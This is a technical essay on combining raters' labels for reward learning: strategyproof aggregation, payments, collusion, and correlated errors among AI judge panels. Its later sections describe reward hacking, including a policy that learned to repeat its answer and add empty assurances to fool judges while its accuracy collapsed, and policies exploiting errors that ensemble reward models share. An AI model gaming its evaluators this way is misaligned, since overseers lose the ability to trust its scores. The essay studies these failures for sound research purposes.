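When reports are points on a line, the median is strategyproof for any number of raters. In the example, the other two reports are 5 and 6, so the rater who wants 2 can move the median only between 5 and 6. As *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) explains, an honest report gives the point in that range closest to what the rater wants. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe every strategyproof method as giving each rater their favourite result from a menu determined by the other raters' reports. Under the mean, this rater can get any result, but has to misreport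 to get 2.

On a line, the median also minimizes the total distance between the result and the raters' ideal points. In the example, the total is 4, versus 4.67 for the mean. If there are several settings, developers can take the median of each one separately. This remains strategyproof if every rater wants the result as close as possible to their ideal point. Jia (2026) proves in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* that with three or more raters, no strategyproof rule that ignores who gave each report has a better worst case than this method. The method's total distance is then at most about 55% above the minimum.

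These results assume that raters care about how far the result is from their ideal point. Raters who label outputs for reward learning are more likely to care about what the trained policy does. In that case, the median of learned rewards is strategyproof only under much stronger conditions.

### How one rater can steer a learned reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues study $k$ raters who each label $n$ fixed pairs of outputs. Each rater's reward for an output is a sum of $d$ known features, weighted differently by each rater. Strategic raters label according to false weights. The developers want the policy with the highest average reward across raters under the raters' true weights.

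Suppose output A scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for wit, while output B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for wit. Ann cares only about accuracy and Ben only about wit, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, A has an average reward of 0.5 and B has 0.375, so A wins. But if Ann pretends to dislike wit by reporting a weight of −1, A appears to be worth 0 to her. A's average falls to 0.25 and B wins. Ann now gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Ben gets 0 instead of 0.5.

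The example shows that the method of Zhong and colleagues is not strategyproof when it maximises average welfare. Maximising the worst-off rater's reward instead doesn't make it strategyproof. If Ben gives each feature a weight of 0.5, A is worth 0.5 to both raters and wins when they are honest. When Ann lies, A's lowest reported reward is 0 and B's is 0.375, so B wins again.

One strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. The following example adapts the proof. Ten honest raters care only about accuracy, which they give a weight of 1. An eleventh rater cares only about mentions of a product. None of the eleven cares about bullet points. Weights can be as large as 10.

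| Output | Accuracy | Product mentions | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

With honest labels, A wins with a total reward of 9.999. If the eleventh rater claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 10, B's reported total is 9.9995 and B wins. The lie raises the eleventh rater's true reward by 0.01, while the other ten lose almost all of theirs. We can bring B's true value as close to zero as we like by making the product mentions rarer.

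Developers could stop this attack by rescaling every rater's weights to the same length, so that the eleventh rater could no longer outweigh ten people. Ann's misreport would still work, because her false weights of 1 and −1 would shrink to 0.71 and −0.71, and B would still beat A by 0.53 to 0.50 in total reported reward.

A pooled fit is vulnerable to a different kind of lie because it ranks outputs by Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with pointing out that this can give raters a reason to misreport. Suppose again that 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B ranks first because it wins 70% of its pairwise comparisons, while A wins 60%. If more than a third of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's share falls below 60% and A ranks first.

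To use these tricks, raters need to know roughly what the others want and how developers combine the labels. A contractor who judges isolated pairs may know neither, but an organised group on a public rating site could find out much more.

### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can lose at least $(k-1)/k$ of average reward on a scale where the best policy is worth about 1. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. According to the theorem, any strategyproof voting rule that involves no chance and can elect at least three different candidates is a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects one particular voter's favourite.

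The argument turns an election into a reward-learning problem:

1. Take any election with $k$ voters. Create one prompt with one output for each candidate, and give each output a feature of its own, so that a rater's weights can express any ranking.
2. Replace each voter with a rater who has the same ranking. The rater's reward is 1 for their favourite output, $1-\eta$ for the next and close to 0 for the rest, where $\eta$ is tiny.
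3. Run the training method and elect the candidate whose output it chooses. If a voter could gain by misreporting a ranking, the matching rater could gain by misreporting rewards. A strategyproof training method therefore gives a strategyproof election.
4. By the theorem, the election either has a dictator or has at most two possible winners.
5. If it has a dictator, suppose everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last and agrees on another output, which the dictator ranks second. The dictator's favourite has an average reward of about $1/k$, and the other output has nearly 1. The loss is therefore nearly $(k-1)/k$.
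6. If only two outputs can ever win, suppose all raters agree on a ranking that puts both near the bottom. The winner is then worth almost nothing, although another output is worth 1 to everybody.

For methods that involve chance, the proof uses a later theorem by Gibbard, which allows only random mixtures of dictatorships and rules limited to two fixed outputs. Suppose each rater has a different favourite, but all share a second choice. No dictator will pick the shared second choice, and if there are many outputs, the two-output rules will rarely include it. Yet the second choice has an average reward of nearly 1, while every other output has about $1/k$.

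This extension is less secure than the proof for methods that don't use chance. Gibbard's later theorem requires honesty to be best for every set of utilities that fits a voter's ranking, but the construction checks this for only one set per ranking. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has an explicit description of all strategyproof methods for people who compare lotteries by expected utility.

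By the theorem, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best average reward, or 10% with ten raters. If rewards are never negative, developers can reach that level by picking a rater at random and using that rater's favourite policy, because each rater then has a $1/k$ chance of getting at least as much reward as the best policy would give them.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

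Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that developers can set each feature independently. Formally, the average feature values that policies can produce form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions. The best policy for any set of weights then maximizes each feature with a positive weight and minimizes each feature with a negative weight. Only the sign of each weight matters, so raters in effect vote yes or no on each feature separately.

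In the example of Ann and Ben, a policy could then offer 0.75 for accuracy together with 0.5 for wit, and Ann would have no reason to lie. The assumption also rules out the elections in the proof, where choosing one output means giving up the others. It is a strong assumption for a chatbot, because a reply can't be both as detailed and as short as possible, and many disagreements between raters are about such conflicts.

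Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate. It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of weights $\hat\theta_i$ to each rater's own labels.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set that contains the weights the rater may plausibly have used. Its radius is about $\sqrt{(d+\log(k/\delta))/n}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. The set is wider in directions in which the rater's pairs hardly differed.
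3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median of each feature's weight. Do this for every possible choice, and collect the resulting medians.
4. Score every policy by its lowest reward under any of those medians.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three raters' weights for detail are 2, 1 and −1. The mean is 0.67, so a method that uses means makes replies as detailed as possible. If the rater who dislikes detail claims a weight of −4, the mean falls to −0.33 and replies become as brief as possible. The median is 1 in both cases. A rater who disagrees with the median's sign can't change it by exaggerating, and a rater who agrees with it has no reason to misreport. The algorithm is therefore fully strategyproof when the reported weights are known exactly.

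In practice developers have only estimates, and a rater may gain by exaggerating. Suppose a feature can range from −1 to 1 and its plausible median weights run from −0.2 to 0.8. Either a positive or a negative setting could be harmful, so the pessimistic policy leaves the feature at 0. A rater who mildly favours the feature might claim to love it. That could move the whole range of weights above 0, and the policy would then set the feature to 1.

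The first guarantee limits the gain from such misreporting. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Halving this limit takes about four times as many labels. The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the rater's pairs cover all the policies that training might produce. Most guarantees in this field need good coverage only of the best policy, but a misreport could lead to almost any policy. Raters can't change $\kappa_i$ because the developers choose the pairs.

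The second guarantee limits how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. If raters are honest, the shortfall is at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C_2\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\kappa^*,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy by the rater whose pairs cover it worst. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the same bound holds if raters exaggerate, since it never pays them to reverse the sign of a weight.

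The term with $C_1$ comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as raters are added. But the other term contains $k\sqrt{d/n}$, so it grows with every new rater unless each rater supplies more labels. If the number of raters doubles, each must give about four times as many labels to keep this term from growing, or eight times as many in total. For both terms to shrink at the same rate, $n$ must grow like $k^3$. Ignoring constants, that means 1,000 labels from each of ten raters, or a million from each of 100.

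The factor $k$ may be a weakness of the proof rather than the algorithm. The proof replaces true weights with estimates one rater at a time and adds up $k$ possible shifts in the median. Yet if every rater's estimated weight for a feature is within 0.1 of the truth, the median estimate is within 0.1 of the true median, however many raters there are. The bound is ten times worse for ten raters with identical tastes than for one of them alone, although extra labels from people who agree should help.

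The claim that the other term shrinks has a more serious problem, because its proof in effect assumes that the population's mean and median are equal. The two can have opposite signs when a majority with mild preferences disagrees with a minority with strong ones, as in the earlier panel. If 60% of people give detail a weight of 1 and 40% give it −10, the algorithm makes replies as detailed as possible, which is the worst setting for average reward. More raters and labels make this outcome more certain. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so the size of these errors on real preferences is unknown.

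### Voting on each choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how developers should combine raters' weights once the raters have reported them, leaving aside how to estimate rewards from noisy labels. They assume that the deployed model faces a known set of choices between two outputs. Developers settle each choice by a vote, predicting each rater's vote from the weights that rater reported. A rater can't gain by lying in a vote between two options, so the method is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model can match the average effect of all these votes on every rater's welfare, exactly or as closely as developers like.

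A special case answers each query as a randomly chosen rater would. Rater $i$'s report matters only when the method draws rater $i$, and in that case rater $i$ does best by being honest. However, the loss in welfare has no limit in the worst case. Suppose nine raters prefer A by 1 unit and the tenth prefers B by 10. B gives more total utility, but the method picks A nine times out of ten, which is worse than tossing a coin. This unlimited loss differs from the earlier $1/k$ guarantee because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so it can be negative.

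In calculations based on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, the last from 2,387 people, this method lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. The loss was limited because the data lacked the extreme pattern in the worst case. The participants had no reason to misreport, so the results show how much welfare is lost by using the protection but don't test how well it works.

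The same work shows that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if raters always choose the output they prefer and the training queries match those in deployment. The pooled model's choices between outputs then match the average effect of the raters' votes. This is compatible with the Borda example because the developers there search for the output with the highest reward, while Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model uses its learned scores as probabilities and picks the lower-scoring output some of the time. Training or best-of-n sampling that pushes hard towards the top score restores the incentive to misreport. The incentive also returns if raters' honest choices are partly random, because a rater who would naturally choose A 73% of the time gains influence by choosing it every time.

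### Payments for honest reports

Developers could instead use payments to discourage lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers groups that report whole reward models to a developer who maximises total welfare. Without payments, honesty is generally not a group's best strategy unless the group is indifferent between all outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places this work among methods based on Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, in which people pay for the harm their reports cause to others.

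VCG payments would remove Ann's reason to lie in the example with two outputs. Without her, the developers would choose A, which is worth 0.5 to Ben. If she is honest, they still choose A and she pays nothing. If she lies, they choose B and she must pay the 0.5 that Ben loses. That leaves her with $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$, less than the 0.5 she gets by being honest.

The calculation assumes that Ann values money and policy on the same scale and can afford to pay. Charging raters may suit companies that jointly fund a model, but it suits contractors less well because they expect to be paid. A wealthy campaigner might accept the charge and misreport anyway.

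*Peer prediction* pays raters according to how their answers relate to those of other raters, so developers don't need to know the right answers. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree, but they can then earn the maximum by always choosing the left-hand output. Later versions pay for correlation. For example, developers can take the rate at which two raters agree on the same pairs of outputs and subtract the rate at which their answers match on different pairs. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs and match by chance 50% of the time, so they earn 0.18 per pair. Two who always choose the left-hand output earn nothing, but two who always choose the longer output earn 0.5 per pair if that output is on the left in half of the pairs.

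The usual guarantee in peer prediction is weaker than strategyproofness. Honesty is a rater's best response if the others are honest, but other equilibria may leave raters as well off or better off, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to training and evaluating language models, and proves that honesty is an equilibrium in this sense.

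Even if everyone else is honest, the form of payment matters. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that under existing methods honesty maximises a rater's expected score. If developers pay a bonus only for very high scores, a rater might prefer to gamble on a dishonest report. The paper proposes a stricter condition, under which honesty is best for any payment that rises with the score, and a mechanism that meets it for questions with two possible answers. All these payment schemes rely on raters wanting money. A rater who cares more about the final policy can still sacrifice some pay to influence it.

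### Weights that depend on later outcomes

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence itself as the reward for accuracy. Training runs in rounds, for example one a week. In each round, every rater reports the probability that A is better than B for a set of pairs, and the developers take a weighted average. After deployment, they observe which output customers preferred. They then multiply each rater's weight by

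$$1-\alpha \times (\text{mean squared error of the rater's reports}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and each outcome counts as 1 or 0.

A rater who wants as much weight as possible should report their true belief. If a rater thinks customers have a 70% chance of preferring A, reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. Exaggerating therefore lowers the rater's weight on average.

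Hao and Duan prove that over $T$ rounds with $N$ raters, the total error of the weighted average exceeds that of the best single rater by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. The bound on the excess per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Reporting 50% for every pair would never give a squared error above 0.25, and with 100 raters the bound takes 332 rounds to fall below 0.25, which is more than six years of weekly training. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, the method learned faster than the mean or median, but the simulated raters did not try to steer the policy.

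The result depends on raters wanting weight for its own sake. Hao and Duan say that raters can gain by misreporting when the median is used, unlike in the example at the start of this section, because they assume that raters want their own report to be the one chosen. A rater who wants a formality of 2 would then report 5 if the median will be 5. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about the policy. Such a rater could build up weight with accurate reports and then use it on the pairs that matter most. With 50 pairs per round and a step size of 0.2, a lie about one pair reduces the rater's weight by at most about 0.4%.

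The method also needs something to check raters against, in this case the customers' verdict on each pair. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses a check that is easier to obtain. Users compare replies from two models, one of which the developers know to be better, and users who tend to prefer the better model's replies get more weight. A strategic user could pass this test too, by answering honestly except on subjects where they want to steer the result.

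| Method | Assumed aim of raters | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | A policy that suits their own tastes | Records of who gave each label, and features that vary independently |
| VCG payments | Both a suitable policy and money | The power to charge raters, and rewards measured in money |
| Peer prediction | Money | Several raters for each pair, who don't coordinate |
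| Hao and Duan's weights | Influence for its own sake | Later evidence of which output was better |

### Saboteurs and groups

Strategyproofness alone gives little protection against a hostile rater. Suppose a saboteur wants to make the other raters' average reward as low as possible, so the saboteur's own reward is minus that average. Under a strategyproof method, the saboteur can do no better than report this reward honestly, and so can do no more damage than a sincere rater with exactly opposite tastes. That damage could still be severe, because a dictatorship is strategyproof and a hostile dictator would control the whole policy.

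Any limit on the damage must therefore come from the particular rule. With a median for each feature, one saboteur can reverse a setting only if the honest raters are within a vote of a tie. The pessimistic step also lets a saboteur stop the policy from pursuing a feature without turning the policy against it. Suppose three raters' weights for accuracy are 0.3, 2 and 2.5, each known to within 0.5. The median is at least 1.5, so the policy makes replies as accurate as it can. If a saboteur replaces the rater with a weight of 2.5 and reports −10, the median falls to 0.3 and might be as low as −0.2. The policy then leaves accuracy at the middle of its range.

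Groups raise a different problem, because the definition of strategyproofness considers only one liar at a time. Suppose three raters have these weights, and each feature can range from −1 to 1:

| Rater | Detail | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Cara | 3 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | 3 |
| Eve | −4 | −4 |

If everyone is honest, both medians are −1 and both features go to their minimum. Cara and Dev each get −2, and Eve gets 8. No rater can gain by lying alone. But if Cara claims to like humour and Dev claims to like detail, both features go to their maximum. Cara and Dev each get 2, Eve gets −8, and the total falls from 4 to −4. Lying together can also raise the total. If Eve's weights were both −1, the same two lies would raise it from −2 to 2.

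The deal is hard to enforce if developers keep the labels private. Once Dev has lied about detail, Cara does better by telling the truth about humour, which gives her 4 instead of 2. Dev has the same incentive, so a strategyproof rule discourages informal pacts between people who can't check each other's labels. The rule doesn't stop one person who controls both accounts.

VCG payments can fail more completely when raters collude. Suppose an honest rater prefers A by 5 units, and two colluders prefer B by 1 unit each. A should win by 5 to 2. If each colluder claims to prefer B by 10 units, B wins. Neither pays, because the other's claim alone would have made B win.

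Under Hao and Duan's method, colluders can't raise one another's weight if the customers are independent of them. They could still earn weight separately and then lie about the same pairs in the same round. If the customers' verdicts come from a public product, the colluders could also pose as customers, and each false verdict would take weight from the raters who answered honestly.

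## Errors that raters share

A *shared error* is an error that several raters make in the same direction on the same output. Raters can share errors without colluding. If most raters on a panel favour confident answers even when those answers are worse, a majority vote, a median and a trimmed mean will favour them too. A high breakdown point doesn't help, because it protects only against a faulty minority. Shared errors limit what a developer gains by adding raters, and the raters' own scores don't show how large these errors are.

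### How many raters a panel is worth

Suppose that $J$ raters score an output, that each score is the true quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of two raters have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error $\bar e$ is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}.$$

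With independent raters, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The correlated panel is therefore only as accurate as a panel of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent raters, which is its *effective number of raters*. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling.

| Raters | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
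| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.2 |

Nine raters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.45 give about as much information as two independent raters. As the panel grows, the effective number of independent raters approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so even a correlation of 0.1 keeps it below ten.

### Nine AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven developers. The models answered three sets of 1,000 questions. In two sets, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, and in the third, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct.

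On the main set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). They counted as 2.35 and 2.48 on the other two sets. On RewardBench, a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges counted as 1.99 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions in the main set. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the main set, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. A developer would need questions with known answers to find out which judge was best.

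Rewording the prompt or changing the randomness of the judges' answers made almost no difference to the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Using judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and a panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers had an effective number of 1.93.

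*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so models don't appear similar just because both are usually right. This agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and between more accurate models. Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and replacing them with stronger ones may not make the panel more independent if errors become more alike as accuracy improves.

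Some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous questions, because a judge was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with most people. Only 179 questions in the main set had at least 80% agreement among people, but on those the nine judges were still equivalent to just 2.67 independent judges.

Kohli also estimates that human panels have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. The estimate treats people as interchangeable, using ten labels per question drawn at random from all the human answers. It also favours the humans, because their majority defined the correct answer, so an error that most of them made would have counted as correct.

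More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. On the main dataset, independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%, 22 points above the actual panel. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that raters err independently, reached 70.7%, below the simple majority vote. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on known answers gave 72.2%. Across all four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on another dataset.

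### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each rater's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$. If the parts are independent of each other and the individual parts all have the same variance, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

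where $D$ is disagreement, the average squared distance between the raters' scores and the panel's mean. Averaging reduces the individual part but leaves the shared part untouched. Disagreement depends only on the individual part.

If each of the nine raters in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.45, has an error variance of 1, the shared part of the error has a variance of 0.45 and the individual part 0.55. Their average has an error variance of $0.45+0.55/9=0.51$, and their expected disagreement is 0.49. Nine independent raters, each as accurate as these, would have a higher expected disagreement of 0.89, but their average would have an error variance of only 0.11.

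We can't identify the shared part of the error from the scores alone, for the same reason that we can't separate true value from bias in the rater-embedding model. If an output's quality were higher by any amount $h$ and every rater's error were lower by $h$, the scores would be the same. For example, if three raters give a long answer 7, 8 and 9, they may be right on average or may all be overrating it because of its length.

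Low disagreement is therefore evidence that raters are consistent, not that they are right. Disagreement can still help developers find ambiguous prompts or careless raters. Afrin and Shihab tested whether it is also useful for choosing training prompts. In three pairs of training runs, a separate judge scored models slightly higher, by 0.023, when they were trained on prompts the judges had disagreed on than when they were trained on prompts chosen at random. The 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so it remains unclear whether choosing prompts this way helps.

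### Choosing the best of many outputs

A small shared error can matter a great deal once a policy searches for high scores. Suppose a developer draws $K$ outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. If $z_k$ is the panel's average error on output $k$, the chosen output's score can exceed its true quality by at most the largest $z_k$.

Afrin and Shihab bound this largest error by assuming that extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $\lambda>0$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials $e^{\lambda z_k}$, and each of these averages at most $e^{\lambda^2v/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

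$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k z_k\Big]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The table gives this bound for $K=32$, with an error variance of 1 for each rater. The last two columns show the expected results if errors are normal and independent across outputs, and true quality is normal with a variance of 1. Under these assumptions, the best of the 32 outputs has an expected quality of 2.07.

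| Panel | Variance $v$ | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Nine raters, correlation 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Nine independent raters | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 1.96 |

Nine correlated raters are better than one, but the developer can lose this advantage by drawing more outputs. If the developer draws 1,024 outputs instead of 32, the bound for the correlated panel rises to 2.66, about the same as for one rater with 32 outputs.

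An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt adds to the overstatement but doesn't affect which answer is chosen. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the chosen answer's expected quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound. This second guarantee is very loose, since the shortfall never exceeded 12% of the limit in their simulations with normal errors.

The bound applies if $v$ describes the errors on the outputs that the developer searches. Training a policy changes those outputs, so the error variance can grow if the policy learns to produce answers that all the raters overrate. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that are adjusted based on earlier scores, but only if the limit on extreme errors still holds after each adjustment. They don't claim that the result covers a policy in training.

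They then tried six rules for combining the scores of five reward models. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and each rule picked one answer per problem. With 32 answers to choose from, the plain mean of the five scores picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems (95% interval 5.0% to 15.8%), and the best single reward model did so on 7.5% (3.3% to 12.5%). Three other rules, which used the lowest score, a mean with a penalty for uncertainty, and weights chosen to reduce the variance of the error, each picked a correct answer on 10.8% (5.8% to about 16.7%).

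None of the rules clearly beat the plain mean. The difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is one problem out of 120, and the interval for the gain from weighting ran from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Compared with the average single model, using all five gained 2.8 points (0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the chosen answer's overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139).

The language model solved only 3% of items, and 41% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32 answers. A perfect judge would have scored about 37% on the test problems. Correct answers were so rare that the experiment could have missed a useful difference between the rules. The results also may not hold for a stronger model.

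### Several raters and several reward models

The five scores in that experiment came from different reward models, not different raters. Developers can fit one reward model to labels from 100 people, or ten reward models to labels from one person. In the second case, averaging the models reduces errors that come from the fit, such as those caused by random starting parameters. But if the person prefers longer answers regardless of quality, all ten models can learn that preference, so their agreement is not evidence that it is right.

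Early work on reward-model ensembles found this limit. Coste and colleagues (2023) compared taking the mean of several reward models' scores with two more cautious methods, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement. According to Afrin and Shihab, the last two methods could substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the labels were noisy.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy on their training data could score a policy's outputs very differently once the policy had changed. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, performed better than ensembles whose members differed only in the later training on preferences. But even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors, which policies learned to exploit.

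WARM (2024) averages the parameters of several reward models into one model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Parameter averaging works when the models start from the same pretrained model, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such models also share more errors. *Reward-Robust RLHF* (2024) instead trains the policy on a mixture of the usual reward and the worst plausible reward according to an ensemble. This protects against errors on which the ensemble's members differ, but if they all overrate an output, the worst plausible reward is also too high.

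The judges on an AI panel are only partly independent. They come from different training runs but may have learned from much of the same text and feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested whether such a panel stays reliable when a model is trained on its judgments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Its reward was the log probability that a judge would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" without seeing the right answer.

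With the model acting as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. When training continued well past that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and add empty assurances that no other answer was possible.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again. The policy had learned to produce kinds of bad reasoning that most of the judges accepted. The judges were small, and one of them was the model in training, so accuracy might have held up longer with a stronger panel. But the result shows that judges from four developers can share errors that a policy learns to exploit during training.

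### Modelling the shared error

If developers are willing to make assumptions about shared errors, they can try to estimate and remove them. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that a few hidden factors explain why judges' scores rise and fall together. One factor is quality, and the others are *confounders*, such as a preference for long answers. In the version for numerical scores, their method works as follows:

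1. Compute the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and invert it. The inverse shows which judges remain linked after taking all the others into account.
2. Split the inverse into two parts. One has few non-zero entries and describes direct links between particular judges. The other has a simple structure that a few hidden factors can produce.
3. Take the strongest hidden factor as quality and treat the rest as confounders.
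4. Weight the judges' scores by how strongly each judge responds to the quality factor.

The third step supplies the information missing from the scores. It works if quality is the main reason the judges' scores correlate. If all the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will measure length instead of quality. If developers doubt this assumption, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the quality factor, or preferring a factor that affects all the judges about equally.

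They tested CARE on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 small AI judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, its average error was 5% to 33% lower than the plain mean's. On the six that involved classification or comparison, one of its two versions was the most accurate method on five. But the choice of version mattered. On a dataset of preferences between online posts, one version was right 70% of the time, the plain mean 63%, and the other version 54%.

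Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges wrong answers containing phrases that tend to fool language models. With the phrase "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted 67% of the wrong answers, and CARE accepted none. With the word "Solution", CARE reduced the acceptance rate only from 56% to 37%.

In Afrin and Shihab's comparison, CARE picked a correct answer on 9.2% of problems, 0.8 points below the plain mean, with an interval of −5.0 to 3.3 for the difference. The comparison used only five reward models, so CARE had fewer ratings to combine than it would with 11 to 20 judges. CARE's gains on fixed datasets are promising, but they don't show that it would still work when a policy is optimized against it.

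### Bias on a hidden subset

All the raters may also share a bias on one subject that the developers haven't identified. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to calculate how many labels it would take to overcome this. The argument compares two possible worlds that differ only on a hidden share $\alpha$ of prompts:

- In the first world, answer A is better on these prompts, and labels favour the better answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$.
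- In the second world, answer B is better, and labels favour the better answer with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$.

Let $\gamma$ be the loss from choosing the wrong answer on all the hidden prompts. Gaikwad proves that after $n$ labels, any learner has an expected loss in at least one of the worlds of at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},\qquad \kappa=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

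Collecting more labels can't correct a bias that raters share. Suppose that in one world A is the better answer and labels favour it with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. In a second world, B is better, but labels favour it with probability only $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. Labels then favour A with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in both worlds, so no number of them can show which answer is better.

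The true worst-case loss therefore doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. If a learner picks A on the hidden prompts with probability $p$, it loses $(1-p)\gamma$ in the first world and $p\gamma$ in the second, and one of these is at least $\gamma/2$. Gaikwad's lower bound is correct but far too weak. If the hidden prompts make up 5% of the total and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound after 1,000 labels is about 0.4% of $\gamma$, while the true worst-case loss is still at least 50% of $\gamma$.

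Gaikwad also claims that a tool that flags the hidden prompts would let the learner find the better answer by majority vote. This theorem fails for the same reason. The majority favours A in both worlds, so knowing where raters may be biased doesn't show which answer is right.

The formulas would make sense if labels favoured A in the first world and B in the second. But then the labels would favour the better answer in both worlds, and the problem would be ordinary noise instead of bias.

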